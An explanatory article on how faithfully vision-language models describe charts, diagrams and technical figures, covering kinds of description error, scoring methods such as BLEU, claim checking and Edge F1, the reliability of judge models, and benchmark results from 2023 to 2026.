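# How faithfully vision-language models describe diagrams, charts and technical figures

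## What is a faithful description of a figure?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a figure from a paper, such as a bar chart, a flowchart or a circuit drawing, it can describe what the figure shows. The description is faithful to the degree that its statements are true of the figure, even where the figure is wrong. For example, if a journal prints a chart with a mistaken axis label, a faithful description repeats the mistake.

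A description differs from a caption, the text printed with a figure in a paper. *A Dataset of Alt Texts from HCI Publications* (Chintalapati, Bragg and Wang, 2022) distinguishes the two by their readers. A caption serves everyone and complements an image that the reader can look at, so "Results of the second trial" may be a good caption. Alt text, a description attached to an image for screen-reading software to speak, has to convey the information in the image to someone who cannot see it.

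### From pixels to words

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on these models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. In most current designs the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Further layers of the encoder mix information between the vectors, so that each comes to reflect its surroundings as well as its own patch. A connecting layer then converts the results into the format that the language model uses for words. These converted vectors are the visual tokens, written v below. From them the language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time:

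p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Each factor is the probability of the next word given the words so far and the visual tokens. The words "sales rose in every" make "year" likely whatever the chart shows, which is one reason a false description can read as smoothly as a true one.

Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square 56 pixels wide. Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model family, compresses less severely. It merges each block of two by two visual features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image,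 according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

Much of the older work on image description dealt with photographs. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) classifies false statements in those descriptions by whether they concern an object, an attribute of an object or the whole scene. A typical error is calling apples peaches. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (Cardia, Angileri and colleagues, 2026) explains that describing figures from science and engineering also requires extracting exact values, identifying correlations and trends, and parsing specialised notation.

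### Charts and diagrams

A chart encodes numbers from a table as bar heights or point positions, so anyone who has the table can check a description against it. A diagram encodes relations, such as which part connects to which, what happens after what, or which species eats which. The distinction matters here because descriptions of charts and diagrams go wrong in different ways, but writers do not always make it. *ERUnderstand* (2026), which tests models on diagrams of database structure, notes that people use "diagram" for everything from statistical plots to informal sketches and formal engineering notations, so claims about "diagram understanding" are often imprecise.

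Most diagrams can be translated into a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of nodes and a set of edges that connect them. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, 2024) defines a diagram this way. In a water cycle, the nodes are the stages and the edges are the transitions between them. In a circuit, the nodes are the components and the edges are their connections. An arrow or a line usually marks an edge, but position alone can also indicate one. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition strict enough to score. It requires every node to have a visible text label and every edge to be an ordered pair of a source and a target, with a type if the legend defines types. A two-way or undirected connection counts as two edges, one in each direction.

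Take an invented flowchart for a laboratory procedure. It has five boxes: "Collect sample", "Filter", "Measure", "Stable?" and "Report". Its edges are

- Collect sample → Filter
- Filter → Measure
- Measure → Stable?
- Stable? → Report, labelled "yes"
- Stable? → Filter, labelled "no"

The nodes and directed edges together are the diagram's topology. With the two labels added, the list contains everything a technician can learn about the procedure from the flowchart. Recolouring the boxes or turning the page sideways would not change any entry, and the direction of the arrows gives the order of the steps. Diagrams in practice are often larger. The 19,200 computer-generated ones that Guo and colleagues built average about 13 nodes and 23 edges. Some figures cannot be described this way, such as an anatomical cross-section whose shapes carry the information, and Hou and colleagues do not cover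 such cases.

### Four levels of description

Charts have no equally tidy list of contents, because people find very different things worth saying about the same chart. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) derived four levels of content from 2,147 sentences that 120 online participants had written about 50 charts. Many researchers who study chart descriptions now use these levels. The examples below describe an invented line chart of visits to a town museum, with one line for tourists and one for residents.

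| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construction | Chart type, title, axes, labels, colours | "The chart plots yearly museum visits, from 0 to 50,000, for the years 2005 to 2014." |
| 2. Statistics | Extremes, averages, correlations, comparisons of points | "Tourist visits peaked at 42,000 in 2009 and were lowest, at 6,000, in 2010." |
| 3. Trends | Patterns and exceptions that a viewer perceives | "Tourist visits climbed steadily, collapsed within a year and have only partly recovered." |
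| 4. Outside context | Causes, events, expert knowledge | "Tourists stopped coming because the ferry company cancelled its summer route." |

Each level needs a different kind of check. A reader can check a level 1 sentence against the image alone. For level 2, the best test is the data table. Without it, a reader can estimate values from the axis, so "about 42,000" may be faithful to an unlabelled point, but "42,137" is more precise than the chart supports. Level 3 requires judgement, since two careful people may disagree about whether a rise is steady. At level 4, the image can't settle the question; the story about the ferry may well be true, but nothing in the museum chart confirms or refutes it. In their first round of sorting, Lundgard and Satyanarayan had already separated out content "not represented in the visualization itself".

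Researchers treat information from outside the chart in incompatible ways. In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) class it as a factual error, which they call "out-of-context". Their example is a sentence about Vietnamese voters attached to a chart that has one line for all Asian voters. *MatplotAlt* (2025), which presents a software library that adds alt text to Python charts, counts outside context as a formatting mistake when the user has asked only for levels 1 to 3. In *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) reward outside context by giving credit for explaining why a pattern arises. They could do so responsibly because they had the source papers. Three of them checked the reference descriptions against both the chart and the paper's text, and removed claims they could not verify.

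Readers also disagree about which levels are useful. Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked 30 blind and 90 sighted people to rank the levels by usefulness. Sighted readers preferred levels 3 and 4, while blind readers ranked levels 2 and 3 highest. Of the 30 blind readers, 19 said emphatically that a description should leave out the writer's interpretation. When a description is based only on the image, it is therefore safest to count a level 4 claim as unsupported, even if it is true.

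### Faithfulness, coverage and single answers

A good description needs coverage as well as faithfulness. Coverage is the degree to which a description includes what matters in the figure, and a description with none can still be free of errors. Huang and colleagues point out that a captioning system could bring its error rate to zero by deleting every word. Likewise, a blank caption has no factual errors under the criteria in *MatplotAlt*, though it does count as missing context. Chintalapati and colleagues report that in 2022 Microsoft's Office 365 gave true but nearly empty descriptions of two scientific figures: "Chart, bar chart" and "Chart".

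The opposite failure, high coverage with errors, is easier to miss. A long description can mention every series and every turning point, but each added claim is another chance to be wrong. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar content. Wang and colleagues give the example of "A outperforms B" and "B outperforms A", which use the same words but contradict each other.

A faithful description must also be accurate about more of a figure than a single question tests. Many benchmarks show a model a figure and ask something specific, such as which box follows "Filter". Guo and colleagues object that a model may answer individual questions correctly and still omit, reverse or invent other relations in the same diagram. Suppose a model reports each edge correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would report all 23 edges of an average diagram in Guo and colleagues' collection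 correctly only about 31% of the time (0.95²³ ≈ 0.31). Errors in real diagrams probably cluster, so the 31% is only illustrative, but a whole description is still harder to get right than one answer. The person asking a question has also already chosen what to look for, whereas someone who depends on a description often does not know what to ask.

### Kinds of error

Published lists of errors overlap but differ. *MatplotAlt* has 13 categories, several of which concern style, such as repetition. The eight kinds below cover the substantive errors in both charts and diagrams, with examples from the museum chart and the laboratory flowchart.

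- Wrong value. The description puts the 2009 peak at 4,200 visits when the chart shows 42,000. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that converts documents into structured text, includes the same slip: a misread decimal point turns 412.5 into 41.25.
- Wrong label. The number is right and the name is wrong, as when the description credits the 42,000 visits to residents. One error of this kind can spoil a whole table, if every value moves one category along the axis. In the captions that *VisText* (2023) analysed, 86 statements attached a trend to the wrong year or category, and only 12 gave a wrong number.
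- Wrong trend. "Tourist visits fell between 2005 and 2009." Huang and colleagues separately count errors of degree, such as calling a gentle decline sharp.
- Omitted element. The description leaves out the residents' line, or the "Filter" box. This is a failure of coverage first, but it becomes a false statement as soon as the description adds that the procedure has four steps.
- Invented element. The description mentions a "Calibrate" box that the flowchart does not contain. Hallucinated structure is the general name for elements, connections, labels or orderings that a description asserts and the figure lacks.
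- Reversed arrow. "Measure leads to Filter." *Arrow-Guided VLM* (2025) attributes most of the mistakes that GPT-4V and Claude 3, models from 2023 and 2024, made on one flowchart benchmark to missed arrowheads, confusion of incoming with outgoing edges, and misread text.
- Wrong order of steps. "The technician reports the result and then checks that it is stable." Every box is present and correctly named, and the procedure is still wrong.
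- Unsupported explanation. The cancelled ferry, offered on the strength of the chart alone.

Some departures from a figure don't belong on the list. *A Formalism-Aware Reward Loop for Handwritten UML-to-PlantUML Generation* (2026), a study of models that convert hand-drawn software diagrams into code, separates errors that alter meaning from harmless deviations. In one output, the model wrote a decision as a "switch", a branch with any number of cases, where the reference had a plain "if", but the logic was the same. If a model swapped the "yes" and "no" labels in the laboratory flowchart, however, a technician following its description would filter the stable samples again and report the unstable ones.

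Errors also differ in whether a reader can notice them without seeing the figure. *MatplotAlt* calls false content "nonsense" if the text alone gives it away and "deceptive" if only the image could. GPT-4 Turbo made a deceptive error when it described two plots that estimate the strength of each frequency in a signal by different methods. In its description, one plot had no single prominent peak and the smoother one had a distinct spike near 100, but in fact both plots had the spike. Nothing in the wording gives a reader reason to doubt the description, so they would conclude that the smoother method had revealed something the other missed.

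The harm from such an error depends on how the description is used. A blind reader may have no other access to the figure and will take the false peak as fact. In an automated literature review, a misread value enters a table of results, where it can shift a conclusion drawn from many papers. When an AI system checks research, misreading a figure can hide a real contradiction between the figure and the text, or lead the system to fault a sound paper.

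## How is faithfulness measured?

A person can check a description against its figure sentence by sentence, but this is slow. Wang and colleagues spent about 182 hours selecting charts and checking reference descriptions by hand for ChartFI, their benchmark of 896 charts, before scoring any models. Researchers therefore score most descriptions automatically, and every automatic method in use misses some kind of error.

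### Word overlap

The oldest scores compare a description with a reference that people have written or approved. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the proportion of the description's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the description is shorter than the reference.

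Suppose the reference is "Across all five datasets and both training budgets, model A outperforms model B by nearly ten points", and a description swaps the two letters. All 17 words still match. So do 14 of the 16 pairs, 9 of the 15 runs of three and 7 of the 14 runs of four:

BLEU = (1 × 14/16 × 9/15 × 7/14)^¼ ≈ 0.72

BLEU would distinguish "A outperforms B" from "B outperforms A" if each were the whole text, because they share no pair of adjacent words. But the swap lowers the score less as the surrounding text gets longer. In a description of 241 words, the average length of ChartFI's references, the score would still be about 0.98. An accurate rewording can score far lower. "Model B lagged well behind model A on every dataset, whatever the budget" has a BLEU score of zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference.

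Related measures partly address these problems. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference's wording the description recovers, METEOR accepts synonyms and different word endings, and BLEURT is a trained model that estimates similarity of meaning. None of them checks the description against the figure. When Wang and colleagues applied all four measures to seven models, BLEU happened to rank the models in the same order as their own faithfulness score, but BLEURT ranked the least faithful model second. The BLEU scores were only 0.045 to 0.073, although most of the models' claims were true. All the overlap scores dropped further when the researchers replaced their references with 43 descriptions by the people who had made the charts. Word overlap may still rank models roughly over hundreds of charts, but it can't show whether a particular description is true.

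*ChartCap* (2025) redraws the chart from the caption, then measures how closely the new chart resembles the original. The score doesn't depend on a reference's wording, which is useful because human references are not always good. In a comparison on 100 charts, human judges preferred captions from a small model trained on the ChartCap data to captions that people had written. But Wang and colleagues object that redrawing requires details that ordinary descriptions leave out. "Tourist visits collapsed within a year and have only partly recovered" is true of the museum chart, but nobody could redraw the chart from it. The score therefore depends on completeness as well as truth.

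### Checking each claim

A more direct method is to split the description into claims and count the false ones. ChartFI defines

faithfulness = 1 − (erroneous claims ÷ all claims)

If a description of the museum chart makes 20 claims and 3 are false, its faithfulness is 0.85. A judge model (one that grades another model's output) compares the description with the chart image and finds the errors, so the method needs no reference description.

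The formula gives every claim the same weight, so calling a green line blue lowers the score as much as reversing the chart's main finding. Padding also raises the score. Adding 20 true statements about axes and colours to the museum description would raise it from 0.85 to 0.925, even though all three errors remain.

Omissions don't affect the formula, so ChartFI scores coverage separately by matching facts in the description to facts in a reference. For a comparison, it records which two things the description compares and in which direction. "A outperforms B" can therefore match "B trails A" but not "B outperforms A", which fixes the problem with word overlap. However, a true observation counts against the description if it is missing from the reference.

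Wang and colleagues tested how well four automated methods find false claims in chart descriptions. The methods differed in two ways. The checker received either the original description or a list of facts extracted from it. A model then either judged the text directly against the chart image, or read the data off the image so that a language model could write code to test the claims. The test set had 16 descriptions covering 13 chart types, and two of the researchers labelled 938 points in them by hand.

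They reported the results as F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are right, with recall, the share of real items that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Direct judgement of the original description did best, with an F1 of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. Running code on extracted facts had a recall of only 0.73. Direct judgement beat code with either kind of input, which may seem odd, since code doesn't make slips in arithmetic. The researchers traced the mistakes of all four methods to five causes:

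- Data extraction errors. The model reads a wrong table off the chart, and the code then tests the claims against wrong numbers.
- Faulty code logic. The code runs but tests the wrong thing. For example, it accepts that points cluster in a region as soon as it finds one point there. Such errors made up 20.3% of the total, although only two of the four methods use code.
- Lost detail. Extraction shortens "significantly increase" to "increases". If the chart shows a slight increase, the false part of the claim has disappeared before anyone checks it.
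- Misjudgement. The model misunderstands the chart image itself.
- Omission. The checker passes over an error that is there in the text.

The comparison is weaker evidence against code than it looks. When researchers have the table behind a chart, they don't need a model to read it off the image, which removes the first cause. The sample is also small, and its 938 points carry less information than 938 unrelated claims would because points from one description share a chart and a writer. A separate check on 80 descriptions gives some support to the chosen method. The ranking by faithfulness score had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings by human experts. The correlation between pairs of experts was 0.86, though on only 12 descriptions.

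### Scoring a diagram as a graph

For diagrams, a list of nodes and edges is a firmer standard than a list of claims. Node F1 applies the formula above to the boxes, and Edge F1 to the arrows. For example, an invented flowchart for publishing a report has five boxes: Submit (A), Review (B), Revise (C), Proofread (D) and Publish (E). A reviewer either accepts a draft or sends it back, and a revised draft returns to review after proofreading. A model's description names all five boxes and reports five arrows.

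| Edge | In the flowchart | In the description |
|---|---|---|
| A → B, Submit to Review | yes | yes |
| B → C, Review to Revise | yes | yes |
| C → D, Revise to Proofread | yes | yes |
| B → E, Review to Publish | yes | no |
| D → B, Proofread to Review | yes | no |
| B → D, Review to Proofread | no | yes |
| A → C, Submit to Revise | no | yes |

Node F1 is 1.0, because the description has every box and no extra ones. Three of the five reported edges are correct, and the diagram also has five edges, so precision, recall and Edge F1 are all 0.6. If the scorer ignores direction, the reversed arrow between Review and Proofread counts as correct and Edge F1 rises to 0.8. Edge F1 treats all arrows alike, just as the claim formula treats all claims alike, so neither score reflects how serious the errors are. The description omits the loop back to review and has no arrow leading to Publish, so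 an author who followed it would never publish a report.

Guo and colleagues match the reported nodes to the real ones, then count an edge only if it runs between the right nodes in the right direction. Since they represent an undirected line as two opposite edges, a model that reports only one direction gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 for that line. They calculate the scores for each image, then average them within each kind of diagram, so a small diagram counts as much as a large one.

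Typed-Edge F1 also requires the description to report the right kind of arrow when a legend gives different kinds different meanings. Suppose dashed arrows in the publishing flowchart mean "returned to the author", and the arrow from Review to Revise is dashed. If the description presents it as an ordinary step, only two of the description's five edges are fully correct, and Typed-Edge F1 is 0.4.

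Edge scores also depend on the nodes. Four of the five real edges touch Review, so if a description got every arrow right but misread that label too badly for the scorer to match it, Node F1 would be 0.8 and Edge F1 could fall to 0.2. In practice this is rarely the main problem, since the leading models that Guo and colleagues tested score about 97% on nodes and much lower on edges.

The models in that study returned structured lists of nodes and edges. If a description is in ordinary prose, a person or a model must first turn its sentences into edges, and that step can lose details, as ChartFI's extraction of facts can. "After review, the report is revised or published" is easy to convert, but "Review feeds into the later stages" is harder because it could mean one arrow or three.

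### Why answering questions is a weaker test

Many benchmarks avoid all this by asking questions about the figure. Answers are easy to grade, but the score depends on which questions the benchmark includes. For example, it might ask three questions about the publishing flowchart: How many boxes are there? Does Submit lead to Review? What follows Revise? The faulty description gives the right answer to all three, so it would score 100% even though two of its five arrows are wrong.

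Asking whether an arrow runs from each box to every other box doesn't solve the problem either. Five boxes form 20 ordered pairs, and the faulty description is right about 16 of them, or 80%, mostly because there is no arrow to report. The effect is stronger in larger diagrams. A diagram with 13 nodes and 23 edges, about the average in Guo and colleagues' collection, has 156 ordered pairs, and a description that reported no arrows would be right about 85% of them. Its Edge F1 would be zero, because F1 doesn't count pairs that have no arrow in either the diagram or the description.

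Some benchmarks instead put the questions to a reader of the description. In *CapProbe* (2026), which covers images in general, a language model sees only the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture, with the option to decline. This tests the description itself, but the score depends heavily on the reader. Captions from Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 68.7% with one language model as reader, 43.3% with a second and 78.2% with a third. *CapProbe* attributes the gap mainly to guessing, since a reader that seldom declines will sometimes pick the right answer even when the caption doesn't contain it. The three best captioning models ranked in the same order with all three readers, so the method can compare models under one fixed reader, but a score such as 68.7% can't be interpreted as a rate of faithfulness.

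### How reliable are judge models?

Claim checking usually depends on a judge model. An F1 of 0.91 suggests that judges check claims well, but their results are much worse in tests with long captions from stronger writers.

In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro write captions averaging over 200 words for 1,000 images, including 200 charts. Human annotators corrected only the false words, so the differences between the two versions mark each error. Of the chart captions, 41% contained at least one error, most often misread text. Judge models then had to copy each caption and tag every false word. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, reached an F1 of 0.13, and Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 0.12.

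The judges did far better on errors that the researchers had planted. One model altered facts in the corrected captions, and the researchers discarded any changes that a second model caught without seeing the image. Even after this filtering, Gemini-3.1-Pro had an F1 of 0.66. A planted error is an isolated change to a correct text, whereas a real one comes from the same process that produced the sentences around it. A judge's score on planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do in use, although the two tests ranked the judges in nearly the same order.

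Judges may detect errors in chart captions somewhat more easily than the overall results imply. Gemini-3-Pro tagged 40% of the words in misread-text errors, the most common kind in chart captions, but only 9% of the words in errors about spatial relations. The claim about charts is an inference, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues break the judges' results down by type of error and not by type of image.

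The gap between 0.91 and 0.13 comes partly from the task, because finding the exact false words is harder than deciding whether a claim is wrong. The rarity of false claims also matters. The same judge becomes less useful as descriptions improve, because more of its flags are mistaken. For example, if 20 claims in 100 were false, a judge that catches 88% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones would be right in about 92% of its flags. If only 1 in 100 were false, it would be right in about 31%.

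The errors also get harder to see. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 104,000 sentences about photographs and illustrations, not charts, and had people label each one correct or incorrect. Judge models then scored every sentence from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROC, the percent chance that a judge scores a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50.

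| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | Llama 4's | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (109B) | 80.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |

ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023, made errors in 26.6% of its sentences, and good judges caught many of them. GPT-5 made errors in 6.5%, and they were subtler. No judge in the study scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. The judges were also more likely to accept sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though they received each sentence separately with no indication of its position. Saito and colleagues suggest that models favour the general overviews that usually open a caption because their training data contains many of them.

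Judges can still be good enough for ranking models. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) score chart descriptions by deducting points from 100 for errors and omissions. They found a correlation of 0.80 between a GPT-4o judge's ranking of models and people's ranking. But a judge can reach such a correlation while missing many errors, as long as it misses them at a similar rate for every model. The judge in that study works from a checklist based on an expert's description, and the checklist may have no entry for something a model has invented.

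### When the judge has the same blind spots

The table also shows that models tend to be poor at finding errors in their own captions. Llama 4 scored 59.9 on its own captions, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 83.0 on the same ones. GPT-4o was similarly poor at finding its own errors, and gave its own false sentences higher marks than it gave Llama 4's. Gemini-3-Pro, the best judge on average, scored close to chance on its own captions, but every other judge struggled with those too. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since only Gemini-3-Pro was better at finding GPT-5's errors.

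One likely reason is that judge models and captioning models assign high probability to the same text. Saito and colleagues paired sentences with random images, to remove most of the picture's influence, and measured the probability a larger version of Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. It gave the false sentences higher probabilities than the true ones. A captioning model that stops relying on the image tends to write whatever usually comes next, which for a chart might be "rose steadily", and a judge trained on similar text may accept the same words.

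Suppose two models each make 10 false claims in 100, and one of them is closely related to the judge. If the judge catches 9 of the unrelated model's errors but only 5 of the related model's, it will give them faithfulness scores of 0.91 and 0.95, even though they are equally faithful. In ChartFI, Gemini-3.1-Pro graded the faithfulness of models including Gemini-3-Flash. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as a second judge, but they report that comparison for the use of domain knowledge, not for faithfulness. When a judge grades a related model, small gaps between models' faithfulness scores therefore deserve little weight.

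A blind spot shared by a judge and a model it scores doesn't always change the ranking. In *ChartAnno* (2026), a benchmark in which models add annotations to charts, GPT-5.4 was both one of the models tested and the main judge. Removing it from the judges left the order of the five models unchanged.

Using several judges helps a little. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini, detection improved by about three or four points on most of the older models' captions, but it still reached only 57.9 on Gemini-3-Pro's. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that a description is correct, because both may overlook the same error, such as a reversed arrow.

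Researchers can avoid this problem by checking descriptions against data that no model had to read off the image. Guo and colleagues generate each diagram from a graph, so they know every edge in advance, and a researcher who plots a chart from a table can check values in the same way. Published figures seldom come with the underlying graph or table, so people have to check a sample of descriptions against the figures, including descriptions that the judge passed. They need to repeat this check when the model that writes the descriptions changes.

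## How accurate are descriptions of charts?

In late 2023, most chart captions written by AI models contained at least one false statement. Huang and colleagues paid people to check 1,187 captions from six systems, a collection they named CHOCOLATE. The checkers found errors in 974 of the captions (82%) and in 52% of the 5,323 sentences they contained.

### Captions in 2023

Three of the six systems, ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart, were small models trained specifically on charts. In the fourth, a model called DePlot converted the chart into a table, and GPT-4 wrote a caption from the table. The other two, GPT-4V and Google's Bard, were the strongest general vision-language models of the time. Each system captioned 100 charts from VisText, a collection of simple bar, line and area charts, and 100 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that usually prints the number next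 to each bar or point.

Seven crowdworkers, who had first passed tests in spotting errors, labelled every sentence. They looked for wrong values, labels, trends and magnitudes, information from outside the chart, and nonsense such as strings of stray symbols. They also marked bad grammar, which Huang and colleagues did not count as a factual error. Of the individual judgements about whether a sentence was true, 91% matched the majority's. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the crowdworkers disagreed about a fair number of sentences.

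The table gives the percentage of sentences, and of whole captions, with no factual error.

| System | VisText sentences | VisText captions | Pew sentences | Pew captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63 | 17 | 82 | 50 |
| Bard | 30 | 1 | 57 | 6 |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 49 | 10 | 55 | 17 |
| UniChart | 57 | 52 | 21 | 3 |
| MatCha | 39 | 33 | 17 | 2 |
| ChartT5 | 26 | 17 | 8 | 7 |

GPT-4V had the most accurate sentences in both collections, but UniChart produced three times as many error-free captions on VisText because its captions were shorter. UniChart's captions averaged 1.6 sentences and GPT-4V's averaged 5.7, so GPT-4V's had more chances to contain an error. Counting error-free captions therefore favours systems that write very little.

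GPT-4V was much more accurate on the Pew charts than on VisText, probably because it could copy the numbers printed on the Pew charts. In a sample of 30 captions from each collection, 40% of its sentences about values were wrong on VisText and 8% on Pew. For sentences about labels, the rates were 33% and 9%. The Pew charts are otherwise more complicated, and the small models did far worse on them. To test whether printed numbers help, Huang and colleagues plotted one table twice, with and without numbers on the bars, and GPT-4V's caption was more accurate with the numbers. A single pair of charts is weak evidence, but much newer models are also less accurate when the numbers aren't printed.

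Some errors looked rare only because the captions seldom included the kinds of claims where they could occur. For example, captions rarely gave the size of a change. In the VisText sample, GPT-4V did so in 17 sentences and got 4 of them wrong.

### Errors that read well

The small models of 2023 often produced gibberish, which made their failures easy to spot. *MatplotAlt* found no gibberish in 200 descriptions by GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of GPT-4V, but most of them contained at least one error.

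That study began with 50 charts from VisText and 50 from the example gallery of Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. The lead researcher annotated 400 descriptions of these charts, produced by several methods, and added a new error type whenever one appeared. Two team members then together reviewed the descriptions of 20 charts from each set, and stopped because they were finding no new error types. One used a screen reader full time, so he would ordinarily have had to accept such descriptions as true. He judged errors more harshly than the rest of the team because he felt they misled him about what the data showed.

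The team then counted errors in descriptions of 100 new charts from each set. The table shows how many of GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions had each main type of error when the model was given only the image.

| | VisText charts | Gallery charts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, title or other text | 34 | 4 |
| Right value, wrong place | 32 | 9 |
| Missing context | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong trend | 22 | 3 |
| Other false content, undetectable without the image | 22 | 31 |
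| Wrong value | 20 | 7 |
| Wrong chart type | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong axis | 10 | 10 |
| Text cut off | 4 | 20 |
| **No factual error** | **19** | **46** |
| **No error of any kind** | **10** | **33** |

The 19% of descriptions without a factual error on VisText is close to the 17% that Huang and colleagues reported for GPT-4V on charts from the same collection, although the two teams used different error lists and *MatplotAlt* redrew the charts. Some descriptions were cut off partly because the researchers limited the output to 225 tokens (words or pieces of words).

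GPT-4 Turbo did worse on VisText, even though its charts are simpler. One reason is that gallery charts are made to demonstrate plotting features and have fewer clear trends or extremes to report. Another may be that the model relied on remembered facts. VisText charts show real statistics, such as national debts and company sales, and in several descriptions GPT-4 Turbo wrongly placed the lowest point in 2008 or 2009 and cited the economic crisis. It seems to have described what usually happened in those years instead of what the line showed. The researchers suggest that models may invent fewer data points when a chart is unfamiliar, but say this needs more study.

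### Charts from recent papers

ChartFI, the 2026 benchmark from Wang and colleagues, uses much harder charts. The researchers downloaded preprints from January 2024 to February 2026, kept the 54,335 papers that leading conferences and journals had accepted, and extracted 302,977 figures from them. A model picked out the charts and discarded simple ones, such as a line chart in which every line rises. Three of the researchers then removed charts that were unclear, too simple or too similar to others, which left 1,530.

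Each chart also needed a passage of 10 to 500 words in its paper that supported at least three findings. For the charts that passed, GPT-5.2 drafted a description from the image alone, covering construction, statistics and trends. Gemini 3 Pro then used the paper's text to revise the draft so that it emphasized and explained the important findings. Human checkers corrected invented numbers and misidentified extremes, and cut claims they could not verify. The benchmark includes 896 of the 992 descriptions.

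The resulting collection is demanding but skewed towards computer science, which supplies 714 of the charts. Of the 896 figures, 608 contain several charts. Heatmaps, which encode numbers as colours in a grid, are the most common type. The researchers excluded charts that lacked axis labels or legends, so the models were not tested on the badly made figures that appear in real papers.

Seven models each wrote a paragraph of at least 150 words about every chart. Wang and colleagues set this minimum because the models otherwise wrote too little to convey a chart's content. The scores below therefore apply to long descriptions, not to one-sentence alt text. The last column converts each faithfulness score into the average number of false claims in a description containing 40 claims.

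| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | False claims in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 | 0.336 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.947 | 0.315 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.871 | 0.304 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.864 | 0.306 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 | 0.290 | 5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 | 0.246 | 7.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.735 | 0.254 | 10.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash describe charts much more accurately than the other models. The gap between the two is too small to mean much, especially since another Gemini model did the judging. A description from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained more than twice as many false claims as one from either of them. Llama 4 Scout got more than a quarter of its claims wrong.

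The most common mistakes were basic. When a chart showed several variables, models often mixed up which colour stood for which category. They also misread bar heights and line positions, especially when the chart had no printed values, as GPT-4V had in 2023. *ChartDiff* (2026), a benchmark in which models summarise the differences between two charts, also found that charts with several data series were difficult for every family of models. The strongest models handled changes of plotting software fairly well.

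### What a score of 0.95 means

If GPT-5.4 makes 40 claims about a chart and 5% of its claims are false, the description contains two false claims on average. If each claim also had the same 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the probability that all 40 were true would be

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

About one description in eight would then be free of errors. Forty claims is a moderate number for a description of this kind, since the 16 that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand to test their judge averaged 59 checkable claims each. By the same calculation, descriptions with 59 claims would contain three false ones on average, and only 5% of descriptions would contain none.

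However, errors are probably not independent, because one misreading tends to produce several false claims. Suppose a chart compares two drugs, and a model swaps the two lines in the legend. It will then give the wrong final value and trend for each drug and identify the wrong drug as the better one. Wang and colleagues found that misread colours and values led to false statements about trends, comparisons and extremes. Charts also differ in difficulty, so a description of a small bar chart with printed numbers may contain no errors, while one of a dense heatmap may contain ten.

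Both effects concentrate the errors in fewer descriptions, so more than 13% have no errors and the faulty ones average more than two each. GPT-4V's results from 2023 show how strong this concentration can be. On the Pew charts, 82% of its sentences were true and its captions averaged 7.75 sentences. If the errors were independent, about 21% of the captions would have had none. In fact 50% had none, and the other half averaged nearly three false sentences each. On VisText, the predicted share was 7% and the actual share was 17%. Differences in caption length could explain some of the gap, since short captions are more likely to be free of errors, but probably not most of it.

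If half of GPT-5.4's descriptions had no errors, the other half would average four false claims out of 40. Four errors that all come from one swapped legend may be harder to catch than four unrelated ones, because they agree with one another and nothing in the text looks out of place.

The 0.95 also depends on the judge model, which probably misses more errors when a strong model wrote the description. If the judge found only half of GPT-5.4's false claims and never marked a true one as false, the real average would be four false claims in 40 instead of two.

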